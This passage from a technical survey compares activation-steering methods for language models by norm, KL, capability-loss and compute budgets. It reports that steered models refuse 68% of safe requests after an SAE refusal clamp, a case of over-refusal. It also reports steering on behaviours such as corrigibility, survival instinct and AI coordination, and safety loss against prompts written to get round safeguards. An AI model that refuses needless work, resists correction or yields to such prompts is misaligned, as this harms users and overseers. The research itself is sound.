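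PCA and CAA produce vectors of very different lengths, so he matched them by the relative norm of the change they made. In Qwen 3.5 2B, PCA switched English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases on average, and CAA did so in 11.2%. From Chinese to English, the rates were 47.5% and 25.2%. He reports this comparison only at similar relative norms, so we don't know whether PCA would still have switched languages more often at equal coefficients.

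The result also covers only the gain from steering, not the damage. In another test on the same model, strong steering towards Chinese produced Chinese every time but no valid answers to 200 science questions. A direction that achieves more at a given norm might also do more damage.

Norm matching can also show whether any activation change of the same size would have the same effect. At layer 18 with a coefficient of 5, the PCA direction made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same length.

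A random direction can be too weak a control for testing whether a steering vector is specific to its task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares several directions at the same norm. In Qwen, the steering vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction and 0.665 for a steering vector made for a different task. A fair control therefore needs other meaningful directions as well as random ones.

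### Separating the angle from the length

The length of the change, ‖x′ − x‖, differs from the change in length, ‖x′‖ − ‖x‖. If an activation of length 100 turns by 60° and keeps its length, the length of the change is 100 but the change in length is zero. If it instead grows by 20% without turning, both are 20.

Adding a vector usually turns an activation and changes its length at the same time. Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two effects. Let s be the concept's direction, with length one, and r the length of the activation x. The concept score a is the cosine of the angle between x and s, so it is 0 at a right angle and 1 if they point the same way. If u is the unit direction of the rest of x, then

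x = r(a s + √(1 − a²) u).

A steering method can change the score a, the length r, or both. The comparison covers six methods and uses γ for a target score, θ for the original angle to s, and β for a scale factor.

| Method | Steered activation | Keeps the length? | Same score for every token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | x + c s | No | No |
| CAA-r | x + c s, rescaled to length r | Yes | No |
| CAA-m | x + c s, with c set for each token to reach γ | No | Yes |
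| Spherical steering (S) | r(γ s + √(1 − γ²) u) | Yes | Yes |
| Additive spherical (AS) | r(cos θ′ s + sin θ′ u), where θ′ = max(θ − Δθ, 0) | Yes | No |
| Spherical with scaling (SN) | βr(γ s + √(1 − γ²) u) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

The coefficient for CAA-m follows from the first formula. Adding c s changes only the part of x along s, giving

x + c s = (ra + c)s + r√(1 − a²) u.

For the new score to be γ, the part along s divided by the part along u must equal γ/√(1 − γ²). Solving for c gives

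c = r(γ√(1 − a²)/√(1 − γ²) − a).

The experiments tested the methods on seven models: the 1B, 8B and 70B Llama chat models, the base 8B Llama, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, and Gemma 2 9B. The four datasets were TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB for positive sentiment, and CivilComments for toxicity. Each direction was built from 256 contrasting pairs and used to steer every token at one layer, three-quarters of the way through the network. The measures of damage were perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

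The first experiment tested whether the concepts showed up in an activation's direction or its length. For SST-2 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a simple classifier was right 92.5% of the time with the full activation, 92.4% with only its direction and 53.4% with only its length. The other models and datasets gave similar results. This seems to support methods that rotate the activation and keep its length, since the length carries almost no information about the concept.

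The comparison between S and CAA-m tests that idea. Both give every token the same final direction, but S restores the original length and CAA-m lets the activation grow. For an activation of length 100 that starts at a right angle to s, a target score of 0.7 has these effects:

| Method | Final length | Length of the change | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 100 | 76 | 0 |
| SN with β = 1.2 | 120 | 85 | 20 |
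| CAA-m | 140 | 98 | 40 |

All three methods leave the activation about 46° from s. S makes the smallest change, but at high strength it had much higher perplexity than CAA-m and usually lower MMLU accuracy. Their task scores were similar on average. In this example, an 80% cap on the relative norm would allow S and exclude the two gentler methods.

SN isolates the effect of length because β changes only the length. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, followed by the gain in task score in percentage points.

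| Target score | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task gain, original length | Task gain, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At a target of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, but perplexity was still 83.5 times its normal level. The task score varied by less than 2.5 points across the four lengths tested, from 10% shorter to 20% longer. The model is badly broken at this target and the task gain is smaller than at 0.3, so there is no practical reason to use it. At 0.3, where steering achieves most of its gain with modest damage to the model, the extra length makes almost no difference. The experiment is good evidence that preserving length doesn't protect a model from strong steering, but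 weaker evidence that lengthening activations is useful in practice.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information other than the concept. A simpler possible explanation is that these models rescale an activation before each layer processes it, so the next layer computes essentially the same output for S and CAA-m. Under CAA-m, the model then adds that output to a longer vector, so the vector's direction changes less. Later layers may therefore amplify the disturbance less.

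Matching the average angle does not make two methods equivalent. For CAA, CAA-r and AS, the researchers searched for the strength at which the average concept score reached the target. CAA and CAA-r then performed almost identically, so restoring the length made little difference. AS also preserves length and had the same average score as CAA-r, but it spread that score differently over the tokens, and its perplexity was much higher at high strength.

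Even when the length and the concept score are fixed for every token, the rest of the activation can still turn. Turning u by 0.2 radians (about 11°) while holding the other two quantities fixed raised perplexity by 22 to 23% on average. The increase was larger for turns along directions in which activations naturally vary a lot.

### How many tokens receive the push

A norm or an angle measures the change at one token, so the total change also depends on how many tokens a method steers. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) has to use very different ranges of steering strength depending on which tokens it steers. In Gemma, its largest coefficient is 50 for only the last prompt token or only the generated tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens, and 3 for the prompt and output together. In Llama, the corresponding limits are 80, 5 and 3.

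Herbster and colleagues tested two choices of tokens with the same layer and coefficient for each method. The table shows honesty scores out of 100. Without steering, the model scored 24 when told to deceive and 93 when told to be honest.

| Method | All tokens | Generated tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steering | 75 | 38 |
| Target steering | 77 | 42 |
| Mirror steering | 62 | 42 |

Fixed steering beats mirror steering by 13 points when both can act on every token, but trails it by four when they act only on generated tokens. The scores have margins of error of about three points, so the four-point gap is closer to a tie than a reversal. Steering the prompt probably helps so much because the prompt contains the instruction to deceive.

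A method can also vary its strength over time. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared a single SAE feature with a mean-difference vector like CAA's. On school mathematics problems, a constant push along the SAE feature could make Gemma 2 2B repeat the word "Since" indefinitely. Xie therefore reduced the coefficient with each generated token t:

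cₜ = c / (1 + ωt)ᵏ.

With c = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the coefficients for the first four tokens are 400, 119, 50 and 26. The sum over all tokens stays below about 647, however long the answer is. A constant coefficient of 400 would add up to 800 after two tokens and 40,000 after 100. Xie also usually rescales the steered activation to its original length, so even the large first coefficient changes the activation's direction but not its length.

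| Model and test | Unsteered | Mean difference | SAE feature, decaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 5.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 22.3% | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SVAMP | 64.7% | 54.5% | 68.6% |

SVAMP is another set of arithmetic problems. The SAE feature does better on the first and third tests, but this depends on the schedule. In the smaller model, performance collapsed with a constant coefficient of 600, so the SAE feature would presumably have done worse than the mean difference on GSM8K. Slower decay, with k = 1 or 2, also reduced accuracy in the larger model.

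The decaying schedule may do little more than determine the first word. Adding "Since" to the prompt gave the smaller model 16.4% on GSM8K, almost the same as the SAE feature. On tests of formatting instructions, Xie used no decay, and the mean difference was far better at producing valid JSON, a data format, with 97.6% against 43.9% for the best SAE feature. The SAE feature was better at writing in capitals, with 81.6% against 65.5%. Both the task and the schedule changed, so we can't tell from the paper how much of the difference from the mathematics results comes from the schedule.

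There is no obvious default schedule for which tokens to steer and how strongly. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steers only the first few positions, or just the last token of the prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds that an ordinary written instruction acts like steering that is strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. To isolate the effect of timing, *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) compares rules for choosing tokens using the same direction, layer and strength per token, but a rule that selects more tokens still makes a larger total change.

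### What norm budgets do well, and where they fail

Norms are exact and take little compute. A researcher can calculate one from two activations while the model runs, without a benchmark, a judge or a set of test questions that might favour one method. The absolute norm of a fixed push can be calculated without running the model. Norms also apply to edits that don't add a vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* points out that methods which rotate or interpolate activations have no setting directly comparable to a steering coefficient, but these methods still change an activation x into x′, and the distance between the two can be measured.

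These advantages matter most when two methods act at the same layer and on the same tokens. Matching the norms of their activation changes then rules out the explanation that one method did better because it made a larger change.

An activation's length may be a poor unit for comparing pushes across layers and models. In the layers that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers, activations have average lengths of about 244 to 391, but the average differences between emotional and neutral examples are only 33 to 59 long. A push with a relative norm of 100% would be about seven times as long as this natural difference. The paper predicts that such a push would produce degenerate text, so it does not use the activation's length as its unit. Dividing the push's length by that of the natural difference would instead show how far the push goes beyond what the model normally does, although the natural difference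 depends on the examples chosen.

Equal relative norms can also have unequal effects. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scales the size of the push with the layer's activation length, which is about 75 at layer 22 of a 2B model and 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore give similar relative norms at the two layers, but the outputs became incoherent at layer 24. The paper attributes this to the absolute push, which was 2.5 times larger. Layer 24 is also close to the output, so fewer layers remain to correct the disturbance. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, kept the absolute norm equal and found that the effects differed greatly across depths.

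The model is more sensitive to activation changes in some directions than in others. No norm accounts for this difference, which is the main argument for measuring the shift in outputs instead.

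## Budgets set by output shift and lost capability

A cap on damage, unlike a cap on the edit's length, accounts for the model being more sensitive to some edits than to others. The cap can limit how much the model's predictions change on unrelated text or how far its scores fall on tests of general ability.

### Output shift on unrelated text

In SteerCheck, their August 2026 procedure for auditing steering vectors, Luo and colleagues set the budget by off-target KL. They collect neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour under test. On these prompts they compute the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the steered model's, and take the average:

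κ = average over neutral prompts of KL(original ‖ steered).

They then search for the coefficient c that puts κ between 0.09 and 0.11. The search uses only the neutral prompts, so it can't favour settings that score well on the behaviour.

The argument for measuring edits by KL divergence rather than length is that two activations should count as close if they lead the model to similar outputs. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument for the last layer, where the model turns an activation into probabilities. It shows that moving an activation in a straight line towards one concept in this layer can raise the probability of unrelated words along the way.

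For a small push c v, two approximations describe the cost and the gain:

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

effect ≈ c vᵀg

Here g is the gradient of the behaviour score, the rate at which the score rises as the activation moves in each direction. F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to a push in each direction. KL grows with the square of c because it is zero without a push and never negative, so it starts from a flat minimum.

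Solving the first formula for c gives c = √(2κ) / √(vᵀFv). Putting this into the second gives the effect at a fixed KL:

effect ≈ √(2κ) (vᵀg) / √(vᵀFv).

The length of v no longer matters, since doubling v doubles both the numerator and the denominator. The result depends on how much a direction changes the behaviour relative to how much it disturbs everything else. Doubling the effect along a given direction quadruples the KL.

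### A reversal with two directions

Suppose the activation has two dimensions, with F = diag(4, 0.25) and g = (2, 1). Measured by KL, predictions are 16 times as sensitive along the first axis as along the second. The behaviour responds twice as fast along the first axis.

| Budget | Axis | Length of push | KL | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | First | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Equal length | Second | 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.1 |
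| Equal KL | First | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Equal KL | Second | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

Pushing along the first axis has twice the effect of an equally long push along the second, but the order reverses when both pushes are limited to a KL of 0.02. The second axis then has twice the effect of the first, because pushing along it changes the predictions so little that the push can be four times as long.

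The budget also changes which direction is best. Under a cap on length, the best direction is g, which is (2, 1), and under a cap on KL it is F⁻¹g, which is (0.5, 4). At a KL of 0.02, pushing along g has an effect of about 0.25, compared with about 0.45 along F⁻¹g. At a length of 0.1, the effect is about 0.22 along g and 0.12 along F⁻¹g. A method that picks the strongest direction per unit of length will therefore look poor under a KL budget, and vice versa.

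In real models the sensitivities are far more unequal than 16 to 1. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated F at inner layers of GPT-2 Small by combining the sensitivity of the final probabilities with how the later layers transmit a small change. The sensitivities fell by a factor of more than a million within the first few hundred of the 768 directions. Along most directions, a push had to be very long before it changed the predictions noticeably.

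Their steering method uses this by following a version of F⁻¹g. To test it, they had each method raise the probability of a verb form, such as "runs" instead of "run", to the same level, then measured how far the probabilities of other words had shifted, using KL divergence. The median ratio of CAA's KL to the new method's was 1.4 in GPT-2 Small, 2.2 in Llama 3 8B and 1.8 in Qwen3 8B. Removing F from the new method also raised the KL, by median factors of 1.3, 1.8 and 2.5 in the same three models, so the correction for sensitivity does contribute.

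A method designed to minimise KL has an advantage when KL is the measure of damage. Its advantage over the version without F was no longer significant at the deepest layers tested in the two larger models. The comparison also excluded cases where either method missed the target. The experiment covers only grammar, so it doesn't show that safety behaviours would benefit as much.

### CAA against controls at equal KL

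Luo and colleagues used their KL budget to ask whether a steering vector works because of the concept it represents or whether other directions would do as well. They built a CAA vector to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with users to please them. They then compared it with 960 other directions at layer 28, 320 from each of three families:

- random directions in the whole activation space
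- random mixtures of the eight directions in which activations vary most
- vectors built like CAA's, but with the sign of each pair's difference flipped at random before averaging

All the interventions had the same KL budget of about 0.1. The effect is the average rise, over 128 items, in the model's raw score for the non-sycophantic answer relative to the sycophantic one. CAA's effect was 4.23.

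| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that beat CAA | Share with a cosine to CAA of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Mixtures of eight directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| CAA with random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

CAA passed the test against the first two families but not the third. The researchers had required p < 0.01 after correcting for three comparisons, and the third gave 0.016. They had also required CAA to do better than the controls on the items where it worked worst, and it failed this test against all three families. Its seventh-lowest effect among the 128 items was −1.50, so it pushed the model the wrong way on at least seven items. They had not established how often this second test would detect a real advantage, so the failure is only weak evidence that CAA has no such advantage.

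The third family is a demanding control because many of its vectors resemble CAA's. If every pair gave the same difference, flipping signs at random would produce a vector pointing either the same way as CAA's or the opposite way. Real pairs differ, but they share enough that a quarter of the vectors have a cosine of at least 0.5 with CAA's. All four vectors that beat CAA had a cosine above 0.80 with its vector, so their success is weak evidence that the CAA direction is irrelevant.

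The experiment shows that CAA's exact direction is not essential. Controls with a cosine of about 0.3 to the CAA vector had 73% of its effect on average. Fully random directions averaged 1.12, or 26.5% of CAA's effect. The small-change formula predicts an average of zero for these, since v and −v should have opposite effects and random sampling picks both equally often. A KL of 0.1 is therefore large enough that the formula doesn't capture the whole effect. But reversing the CAA vector reversed the behaviour, with an effect of −3.90, so the result isn't just a general disturbance.

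Raj made a similar check in November 2026 and found little difference between the two ways of counting. He compared 109 CAA settings, from four models and seven behaviours, with random directions, first at equal length and then at equal off-target KL. In Llama 2, CAA's average lead in the probability of the intended answer was 0.164 at equal length and 0.154 at equal KL. In the other three models, the two leads differed by 0.002 or less. Changing the budget can't improve an alternative's results much if the alternative has almost no effect on the behaviour, so the choice of budget is more likely to matter when comparing two methods that both work.

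### The choice of prompts and tokens

The size of the push that a KL budget allows depends on the text researchers use to measure KL. Suppose a push raises one word's raw score by δ relative to the only alternative. The KL is then about ½ p(1 − p) δ², where p is the word's original probability. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so the same push produces about 25 times as much KL on the undecided prompt. The same budget would therefore allow a push about five times as large if measured on prompts with obvious answers rather than on open questions.

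The prompts used to tune the strength can also differ from those on which the method will run. Zhang and colleagues built pairs of edits from the same SAE features, with equal length at every token but different directions, and tested them on "is" versus "are" in Gemma 2 2B. The effects of the two edits differed by an average of 0.561 in raw score. Matching KL separately for each input reduced this gap to 0.015, but using a single strength chosen from other sentences reduced it only to 0.313. In a larger Gemma model, a shared strength reduced the average gap but increased the gap on 216 of 346 inputs. The shared-strength results are more realistic because a method in use normally has to fix its strength in advance.

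Matching can also fail altogether. In a test of "himself" against "herself", only 16 of 40 edits reached the required KL within the original range of strengths. If the failures are the most unusual edits, leaving them out makes the edits look more alike than they are. When Zhang and colleagues extended the range in several tests, the newly matched inputs generally had larger gaps than those already matched.

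The number of tokens matters for a similar reason. Luo and colleagues measure KL over 16 tokens. An average of 0.1 could mean a shift of 0.1 at every token, or no shift at 15 tokens and 1.6 at the last. A disturbance that builds up over a long answer may barely show in the first 16 tokens. Raj measures KL only at the position where the answer begins, using 48 prompts about the six behaviours he is not steering. A KL of 0.1 is therefore a different budget in each study.

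"Off-target" can also mean other words instead of other texts. Wang and colleagues keep the same prompt, exclude the verb forms they want to change, and measure the shift among the remaining words. This separates gain from damage on the target text, but some of the gain may still appear in related words. In the pronoun test, Zhang and colleagues matched KL after excluding "himself" and "herself". All 40 edits of one type reached the required KL, but their effects were further from the reference edit's than they were without rescaling.

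Finally, a KL budget depends on the order of the two distributions. With the original model first, KL is most sensitive to words that were likely under the original model but are unlikely under the edited one. Suppose an edit raises the probability of an alarming word from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20 and lowers the probability of a harmless word by the same amount. The KL is about 0.05, half of SteerCheck's budget. In the opposite order it is about 0.26. For a safety intervention, a rare output that becomes common can be the most serious kind of damage, and the usual order gives it little weight.

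### A fixed allowance of lost capability

A KL budget also counts harmless rewording as damage. A model that always wrote "start" where it used to write "begin" would use up part of the budget without losing any ability. Capping the drop in benchmark scores avoids this and gives a limit that is easier to interpret, such as three points of accuracy.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak et al., 2024) shows why such a limit is needed. The researchers clamped one SAE feature to a high value to make the small model Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. On one benchmark, the model refused 58% of unsafe requests without the clamp, 91% with the feature set to 10, and 96% with it set to 12. But refusals of safe requests also rose, from 6% to 41% and 68%, and the model's MMLU score fell from 69% to 59% and 36%. The model refused none of the ordinary benchmark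 questions, so refusals don't explain the lower score. A written instruction to consider safety raised refusals of unsafe requests only to 70%, but lowered the MMLU score by less than one point. The clamp therefore ranks higher if the only limit is one edited feature, but the instruction ranks higher if MMLU may fall by at most one point.

In *Mind the Performance Gap* (February 2026), Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues found the same trade-off across a wider range of behaviours. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire that selects SAE features and their strengths from a written description of a behaviour. They used it to give two Llama models 14 styles, such as humorous, concise or misleading, while the models answered 171 MMLU questions. They compared it with a written instruction and with both methods together. Another language model scored the behaviour out of 5.

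| Method | Behaviour, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.78 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 85.5% |
| Instruction | 2.98 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the instruction did, but its accuracy was 19.9 points lower in the 8B model and 13.5 points lower in the 70B model. In the 70B model, the best-scoring method on behaviour depends on how much accuracy a method may lose relative to the unchanged model. It is the instruction if the limit is 5 points, the combination if it is 10, and Auto Steer if it is 15. In the 8B model, Auto Steer is not the best at any limit, because the combination has both a higher behaviour score and higher accuracy.

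The comparison is less fair to feature steering than the table suggests. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at the tool's default strength. A weaker setting might have kept more accuracy and still beaten the instruction. They also marked an answer wrong if it wasn't in the required format, so some of the lost accuracy may come from garbled output rather than lost knowledge, though a garbled answer is no better for a user.

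Raj varied the steering strength, which makes his study a better test of what steering can do within a limit. He applied CAA to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and steered each model in both directions on seven behaviours, which gave 56 combinations. The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, a survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems.

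For each combination, he first chose the layer where steering moved the behaviour most. He then tried strengths up to a coefficient of 2 and measured accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (common sense). A strength qualified only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the allowance on all three tests. He kept the qualifying strength with the largest gain, or left the model unsteered if no useful strength qualified.

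Repeating this for several allowances traces part of a frontier, the set of operating points at which a method can't produce more of the wanted effect without more damage. Raj then tested each setting, unchanged, on new questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still moved in the intended direction and the losses stayed within the allowance, with the same margin for uncertainty as before.

| Allowed loss | Combinations with a qualifying setting | Survived on new questions | Survival rate | Survivors as a share of all 56 |
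|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Raising the allowance from one point to three made steering usable in most combinations, and raising it to five added little. At the tightest allowance, the main obstacle was damage rather than weak steering. Of the 24 settings chosen there, 23 moved the behaviour as intended, but only nine stayed within the allowance.

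Some of those failures may not reflect any real loss. Suppose an edit changes the answers to 5% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. Its true effect on accuracy is zero, but the lower end of the 95% interval is about 1.1 points below zero, so the edit would fail a one-point allowance. Raj notes that the results for the one-point allowance may partly reflect this uncertainty. The procedure also picks the strongest setting that qualifies, which tends to favour settings that scored well by chance on the first set of questions.

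The allowance also affects comparisons between models. With an allowance of one point, four of Mistral's five settings survived, but with three points only eight of 14 did, the lowest survival rate of the four models. These numbers are small, so the drop could be chance. The test that ruled out stronger settings also varied by model. MMLU was the most prominent limit in Llama 3.1, while HellaSwag was a frequent one in the other models. A budget that protected only MMLU would have allowed stronger steering in some models than in others for reasons unrelated to how well steering works in them.

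Raj chose the layer before looking at capability, so the figures may also understate what CAA can do. A layer with a slightly weaker effect might have damaged capability much less and allowed a larger gain within the same budget.

### Subtracting damage from gain

Some studies, such as Khoriaty and colleagues' work on unlearning, combine gain and damage into one score instead of capping damage. A November 2026 study of an image generator shows how much the weighting of the two matters.

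Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, tried to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from producing the likeness of particular public figures without affecting its images of similar people. At each token of the prompt, their method measures the part of the activation that points towards the target person and removes it. They applied this rule both to SAE features and to raw activations, using the same prompts and strengths.

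| Measure | SAE features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure of the target (higher is better) | 0.387 | 0.399 |
| Change in other images (lower is better) | 0.0065 | 0.0078 |
| Erasure minus change | 0.381 | 0.391 |
| Similarity retained in related people's faces (higher is better) | 0.848 | 0.722 |

Editing the raw activations erased slightly more and had the better combined score. Editing SAE features disturbed other images less and preserved the faces of related people much better. A cap of 0.007 on the change in other images would exclude the raw version and rank the SAE version first.

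The combined score subtracts damage from erasure, but the damage is only about 2% as large, so the score ranks these two methods almost entirely by erasure. The SAE version would score higher if each unit of damage counted about nine times as much as each unit of erasure. The measurements don't determine the right weight for damage, and a user worried about side effects might well choose a higher one. At a lower strength, the raw version might also match the SAE version's damage and still erase more, but comparing the two at equal strengths doesn't test that.

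### Damage outside the tests

The main objection to these budgets is that they limit only the damage someone has thought to measure. The comparison of RMU with clamped SAE features already showed how much this can matter, because the results on MMLU and web text differed. The newer studies show that an intervention can meet its budget and still do serious harm that the budget doesn't measure.

In Raj's study, settings that met the three-point allowance lowered accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic problems by 10.2 points on average and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6%. He used 64 arithmetic problems, and the accuracy loss was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 combinations, so the average is more reliable than any single result. One possible explanation for the loss is that questions in the three protected tests require a single choice, whereas an arithmetic solution has several steps.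 If steering made each of six steps 2% less likely to succeed, the chance of a correct solution would fall by about 11%.

Across the 56 combinations, larger edits tended to do more damage. The edit's relative norm had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the added loss on Wikipedia text and 0.57 with the fall in arithmetic accuracy. Two settings that meet the same capability budget with very different norms therefore probably carry different risks of unmeasured damage.

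A KL budget covers every possible next word, so it is broader than a few benchmarks, but only on the chosen prompts. Luo and colleagues tested the vectors from their audits of Qwen3-14B and a DeepSeek model on 64 facts. Each question had two versions, one in which the user asserted something false and one in which the user was right. With both models and both ways of scoring answers, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of the four combinations, it also lowered that score when the user was right. The vectors seem to have made the models more inclined to disagree with the user rather than more truthful. A KL budget measured on neutral prompts would not detect this, because those prompts contain no user opinion to disagree with.

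Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity is whether the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity is whether closely related behaviour that should stay the same does so. Robust specificity is whether that related behaviour still holds under unusual or hostile conditions. A typical capability budget covers only general specificity.

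They applied this scheme to steering that makes models less likely to refuse harmless requests, with refusal of harmful requests as the related behaviour to protect. They tested five methods on four models, using versions designed to preserve that refusal. Most of the steered models kept their general abilities, and safety on plainly harmful requests changed by between −0.10 and +0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the requests included text written to get round the model's safeguards, safety fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 0.05 to 0.30.

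One method improved an 8B Llama model's scores on both MMLU and GSM8K, so it would meet any limit on capability loss measured by those tests, but it lowered the model's safety under attack from 0.55 to 0.32. In a Qwen model, the same method lowered the MMLU score by only one point and safety under attack by 0.18. Another method lowered the Qwen model's MMLU score by 29 points, the largest loss in the study, but had the smallest loss of safety under attack, 0.05. A budget based on general ability would therefore rank the two methods in the opposite order from one based on robustness. The second method is still hardly a safe choice, because it also badly damaged the model's fluency and barely reduced needless refusals.

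One answer to the objection is to test more widely. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes 15 metrics, including checks on language quality, general tasks, and safety and reliability. It reports each method's side effects across a range of strengths, so readers can apply different limits to the same results.

Running more tests also makes a harmless edit more likely to fail a strict limit by chance. If each of 15 independent tests wrongly rejected a harmless edit 5% of the time, about 54% of harmless edits would fail at least one. Researchers can reduce this rate by using more questions per test, which takes more compute, or by loosening the limits, which allows more damage.

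The choice of tests can matter more than their number. In the work by Luo and colleagues and by Goyal and Daumé, the missed damage was disagreement with users who were right and compliance with disguised harmful requests, both closely related to the intended change. A few tests of related behaviour would have caught this damage, while tests on a long list of school subjects would not. Raj's arithmetic result is a reason to also keep some tests of abilities far from the intended change.

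## Counting the compute to build, tune and run a method

A cap on damage limits how much an intervention can harm a model, but not how much compute it takes to build, tune and run. Building a method can mean training an SAE, fine-tuning the model or collecting the activations for a steering vector. Tuning it means trying out layers and strengths. Running it adds processing to each query.

### Fixed and running costs

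A developer pays for building and tuning once, however many queries the model answers afterwards. If these fixed costs come to F and each query adds c, the total for n queries is

total cost = F + nc.

Suppose method A has F = $1,000 and c = $0.01, while method B has F = $1 and c = $0.05. A costs $999 more up front but $0.04 less per query, so the two methods break even at 999/0.04 = 24,975 queries.

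| Queries | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,010 | $51 |
| 24,975 | $1,249.75 | $1,249.75 |
| 1,000,000 | $11,000 | $50,001 |

B would be cheaper for a researcher with a few thousand test questions, and A for the operator of a popular chatbot. If A needed another $500 of tuning, the break-even point would rise to 37,475 queries.

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that 80 to 90% of machine-learning work goes into running models rather than training them, which is a reason to care most about c in a widely used product. The paper adds that training compute matters more when developers have to retrain often. This applies to interventions too, since a new version of a model may need a new SAE or steering vector.

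### The extra work on each query

An edit to the stored weights usually adds no compute when the model runs, because the edited model does the same number of calculations as before. Steering adds very little. Gemma 2 9B has activations of 3,584 numbers and performs about 18 billion additions and multiplications per token, so adding one vector at one layer increases its computation by about 0.00002%.

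The compute needed to clamp an SAE feature depends on the implementation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe a common method that runs the whole SAE and adds back whatever it failed to reconstruct. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, this takes about 1.9 billion operations per token, or 10% of the model's own compute. But the unchanged features cancel out, so the code can compute only the change along the clamped feature's direction, which takes about 14,000 operations and gives the same result. The saving is smaller for SAEs that keep only the strongest few features active, because the code has to compute every feature to find the strongest.

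Prompting increases the number of tokens a model processes. The prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which tell a model to work a given concept into its answers, average 93 tokens. With a 50-token question and a 128-token answer, such a prompt increases the tokens processed by 52%. In a conversation of 2,000 tokens, the increase is less than 5%. If the prompt never changes, a server can also store its calculations for the prompt and reuse them, which avoids most of the added computation.

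The unit of compute also matters. Dehghani and colleagues compared versions of an image classifier that cut each picture into patches of different sizes. The version with the largest patches had 95.3 million parameters and took 0.11 milliseconds per image. The version with the smallest patches had 86.5 million parameters and took 7.17 milliseconds, about 65 times as long despite having fewer parameters. Across families of models, they found that EfficientNets gave the best accuracy for a given number of parameters or operations, but Swin Transformers gave the best accuracy for a given speed.

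The same could happen with interventions. A model processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so a prompt can add many operations but little waiting time. A steering vector adds almost no operations, but the code that inserts it may interrupt software optimised for the unmodified model. Steering would then use fewer operations than prompting but might be slower.

### Who should pay for a shared SAE

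Training SAEs is probably the largest one-time use of compute in this field. To produce Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They also stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22,500 terabytes) of activations. They released the SAEs because the resources needed to train them were keeping researchers outside industry from doing more ambitious work.

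A project that downloads one of these SAEs uses almost no compute to get it. One can argue that the project should report only this small amount, since the SAE has already been trained and downloading it didn't cause any more training. Nobody counts the training of Gemma itself as part of a steering experiment's compute. If every project reported the SAE's full training compute, the same compute would also be counted hundreds of times.

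The argument for counting the compute used to train the SAE is that every method in a comparison uses Gemma, but only some use the SAE. Leaving that compute out therefore favours the methods that use the SAE. It also hides how much compute a developer with a different model would need, because Gemma Scope's SAEs work on the activations of the Gemma 2 models.

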